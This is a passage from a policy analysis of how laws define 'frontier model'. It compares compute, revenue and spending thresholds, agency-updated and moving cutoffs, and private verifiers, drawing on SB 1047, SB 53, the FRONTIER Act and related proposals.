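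*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) compares two versions of California's Senate Bill 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, *or* with enough compute that developers could reasonably expect performance similar to that of a model trained with that many operations in 2024. The second criterion would have covered efficient models in later years. The final version dropped it and required more than 10^26 operations *and* a training cost above $100 million, which would have excluded models above the compute threshold once the price of compute fell far enough.

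Bullock and colleagues thought the cost condition would make no difference at first, because any model above 10^26 operations would cost more than $100 million. But Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million. If they are right, the cost condition would have excluded models just above the compute threshold from the start.

Other measures can serve as the second trigger. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) proposes counting the people who interact directly with a model. Some harms, such as those from biased answers, grow with the number of users even if the model is not especially advanced. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests one threshold for general capability and separate ones for particular risks, and crossing any one would be enough. This could cover specialised biological models such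 as ESM3.

Emergency powers can also act as a backstop. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would regulate developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported its introduction in July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that, by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor.

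The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. But this power would reach only models above the compute threshold, so it couldn't be used against a dangerous model that the threshold missed. The threshold would exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026, unless the figures from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish leave out training that the bill counts.

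### Regulating the company

Ball, who criticised compute thresholds in 2024, and Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, want the law to apply to large AI developers, mostly without trying to sort models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI companies change much more slowly than their models, so lawmakers would seldom have to update the rule. American law already regulates many banks and insurers as companies, but medicines product by product. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain the difference by how the risks arise. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, but a medicine that has left the factory normally doesn't become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does later.

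A spending test also avoids some awkward questions about counting compute. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does all its use count as training? If an AI system above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, should the law cover a new model built on that design with less compute? Regulating the company also lets officials deal with risks that don't come from any single model, such as an employee sabotaging security systems or hundreds of small models working together.

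Companies could try to evade the test by splitting their spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already deal with this by looking at who controls the businesses, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. The FRONTIER Act adds together the revenue and spending of affiliated companies over three years.

A more serious objection is that a rule that covers only the biggest spenders may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. In early 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, so under a spending test regulators might have only a few months after a capability first appears before a company outside the rules has it too.

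The spending test also requires judgment. In the sample text, spending counts if its foreseeable aim is a model with abilities comparable to or better than "typical human cognition". A large technology company could argue for years about which of its projects meet that description.

Most current proposals combine tests on models with tests on companies. Which developers a law covers can depend heavily on how it combines them, as two hypothetical developers show. Developer X used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train its largest model, earns $30 million a year, and spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research and development. Developer Y used 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train its largest model, earns $600 million a year, all from AI, and spends $300 million a year on AI research and development.

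| Rule | Condition | Developer X | Developer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption applies | Presumption applies |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, *and* revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Outside the law | Heavier duties |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10^26 operations; for the middle tier, *also* revenue above $50 million *and* at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Outside the law | Lowest tier |
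| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10^25 FLOP, *and* either AI revenue above $500 million *or* AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Inside | Inside |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Inside | Outside |

Because Anthropic's test uses "or", it covers X, which a revenue test alone would miss. Tests on companies can also need updating, though less often than tests on models. *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, an earlier Anthropic proposal, gave a revenue cutoff of about $100 million as an example, a fifth of the figure Anthropic now recommends.

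### Letting an agency change the number

A legislature can write a plain law and leave the technical measure to an agency. Under the final version of SB 1047, a California agency would have set the compute threshold from January 2027, and the threshold of 10^26 operations would have stayed in force until it did. A default like this keeps the old rule in place if the agency is late.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision with reasons. Any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. However, the official could only raise the thresholds. The bill requires the official to take more efficient algorithms into account, but efficiency is mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold, which only Congress could do.

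The dates may also be too far apart, at two years plus 180 days, or about two and a half years. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall almost sixfold if it halved every year, the low end of Ho's range, and about sixteenfold if it fell threefold a year.

More frequent changes make it harder for companies to plan. Hobbhahn and colleagues would revise their tests every six months, so a company could start training under one cutoff and finish under another. A law could avoid this by judging each model against the cutoff in force when its training began. Companies would then know which cutoff applies to their current projects, though not to their next ones, and a new cutoff would take a few months longer to have its full effect.

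US rulemaking procedure makes it difficult to update a rule every six months. According to Bullock and colleagues, an agency usually has to publish a proposed change, invite comments and respond to them, which takes several months to several years. White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. Congress can shorten or waive these steps in the law itself.

Courts may also reject an agency's definition. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that "small electric motors" included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. A court upheld the rule because it found the law ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, courts no longer have to defer to agencies in this way. Bullock and colleagues advise Congress to state explicitly that an agency may define a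 term like "frontier model" and update the definition.

An agency that is allowed to change a threshold's value should also be allowed to change the quantity it measures. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. As ordinary computers got faster, the government had to raise the figure repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. An agency that could change only the value of a compute threshold might have the same problem if training compute stopped predicting capability.

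### Cutoffs that move automatically

A cutoff can also follow the frontier without anyone amending it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* describes a rule under which a regulator notes the largest training run so far and, for the next three months, covers any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. This relative cutoff would give the regulator a much steadier workload than a fixed one. The paper's median forecast is that the rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, although its 90% intervals run from 6 to 35. Its median forecast for the total number of models above a fixed cutoff of 10^25 FLOP rises by 48 in 2028 alone.

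The weakness is that a model can fall outside the rule without being any safer. If the largest training run so far used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the cutoff is 5 × 10^25, and the rule covers a new model that used 10^26. If another company then trains a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the cutoff rises to 3 × 10^26, and the rule no longer covers an identical model released the next quarter. A moving cutoff makes sense if regulators are worried about unfamiliar capabilities, but not if they are worried about a fixed one, such as the ability to help make a known virus.

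Bullock and colleagues discuss a more direct way to target unfamiliar AI models. American chemicals law treats a substance as new unless it is on a government list of those that companies have already manufactured. A similar AI law could cover models until regulators understood their risks well enough, but somebody would have to decide when that point had come.

Regulators could set a threshold relative to the best systems' capability instead of their compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on general benchmarks. If the best score on some index rose from 140 to 150 in a year, the definition would cover every system that scored at least 140. If progress slowed and the best score rose only from 149 to 150, the cutoff would be 149. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that a slowdown could leave very few systems in scope.

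To track a fixed capability, a regulator would have to divide the compute cutoff each year by *g*, the factor by which the compute needed falls annually. Any error in *g* compounds each year. Suppose the cutoff starts at 10^26 FLOP and the regulator assumes a threefold fall each year. After two years the cutoff is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the true rate was tenfold, developers can get the same capability with 10^24 FLOP, far below the cutoff. If the regulator assumes tenfold and the true rate is threefold, the cutoff after two years applies to models trained with as little as an eleventh of the compute that the capability requires. Ho's range for *g* runs from 2 to 50, so neither mistake would be surprising.

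The May 2024 version of SB 1047 avoided choosing *g* by asking whether a model could be expected to match one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. But according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, no model passed that level until xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, so developers would have had to compare their models with one that didn't exist.

### Who would maintain the tests?

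Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. A draft bill called the Great American AI Act would have CAISI suggest changes to the legal definitions, but its provisions on CAISI would expire after three years, according to the Cato Institute. With only three years guaranteed, CAISI might struggle to recruit experts and keep its tests comparable from year to year.

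The FRONTIER Act relies on government-licensed private verifiers. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and a plan for updating them, and could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. Tests could then change without new legislation, but two verifiers might reach different conclusions about the same model, and a developer could look for the more lenient one. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard contract terms to prevent this. It also estimated in January 2026 that organisations specialising in outside safety testing had only a few hundred full-time staff in total.

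An article on Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers. Companies could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Such a body would have the technical knowledge that governments lack, but critics expect the industry to control it. Bommasani points out that there is no established process for reaching scientific consensus on AI policy, and takes the UN's climate panel as a model. The panel has produced a major assessment about every five years, which is far too slow for updating test scores, but a similar body might help settle which capabilities matter.

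Without revealing its test questions, a regulator could publish which capabilities it tests, how it scores them, where the cutoff is and how often the test is wrong. Once it retires a set of questions, it could publish those too, so that outsiders could check earlier decisions. When material must stay secret, an outside expert can sometimes review it and confirm that the secrecy is justified. METR once reviewed an unredacted version of a company's safety document and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

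Outside evaluators would need to see much more than the finished model. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists the model's internal workings, the training process, records of the company's compute use and governance, and interviews with staff. Even checking a simple compute filter requires some of this. *Beyond Training* describes four ways to build a highly capable model below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute when the model answers. An evaluator who saw only records of the last training run could miss the first three. Ansari adds that no regime he studied can independently confirm that a developer has disclosed all its relevant training runs.

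Evaluators would also have to repeat their evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies constantly change their models and the software around them. It recommends that each finding come with the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions are no longer met.

### The cost of each correction

Every correction gives companies and officials something else to disagree about. Suppose a law has five conditions and each has a clear answer for 95% of models. If the unclear cases are independent, all five have clear answers for only 77% of models. Under the cost condition in SB 1047, for example, a developer would have had to work out what its training would have cost at average cloud prices when training began, and the bill relied on the developer's own reasonable assessment.

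Corrections also make it harder for governments to agree on a common rule. According to Maldonado, New York dropped a clause on distilled models as well as its cost condition to match California. Illinois has since copied California's compute threshold too. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that even laws with the same number can diverge if states disagree on the technical questions of what to count.

The burden depends on how a law joins its conditions. If a law applies only when compute *and* revenue are high, a small developer can use its revenue to show that it is exempt, without counting operations. If a law applies to models with either high compute *or* dangerous capabilities, a developer has to show that its model has neither. In the example with 40 models, the "either" rule missed the fewest dangerous models, but only because the regulator tested all 20 models below the compute threshold,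 which a filter is meant to exempt from testing.
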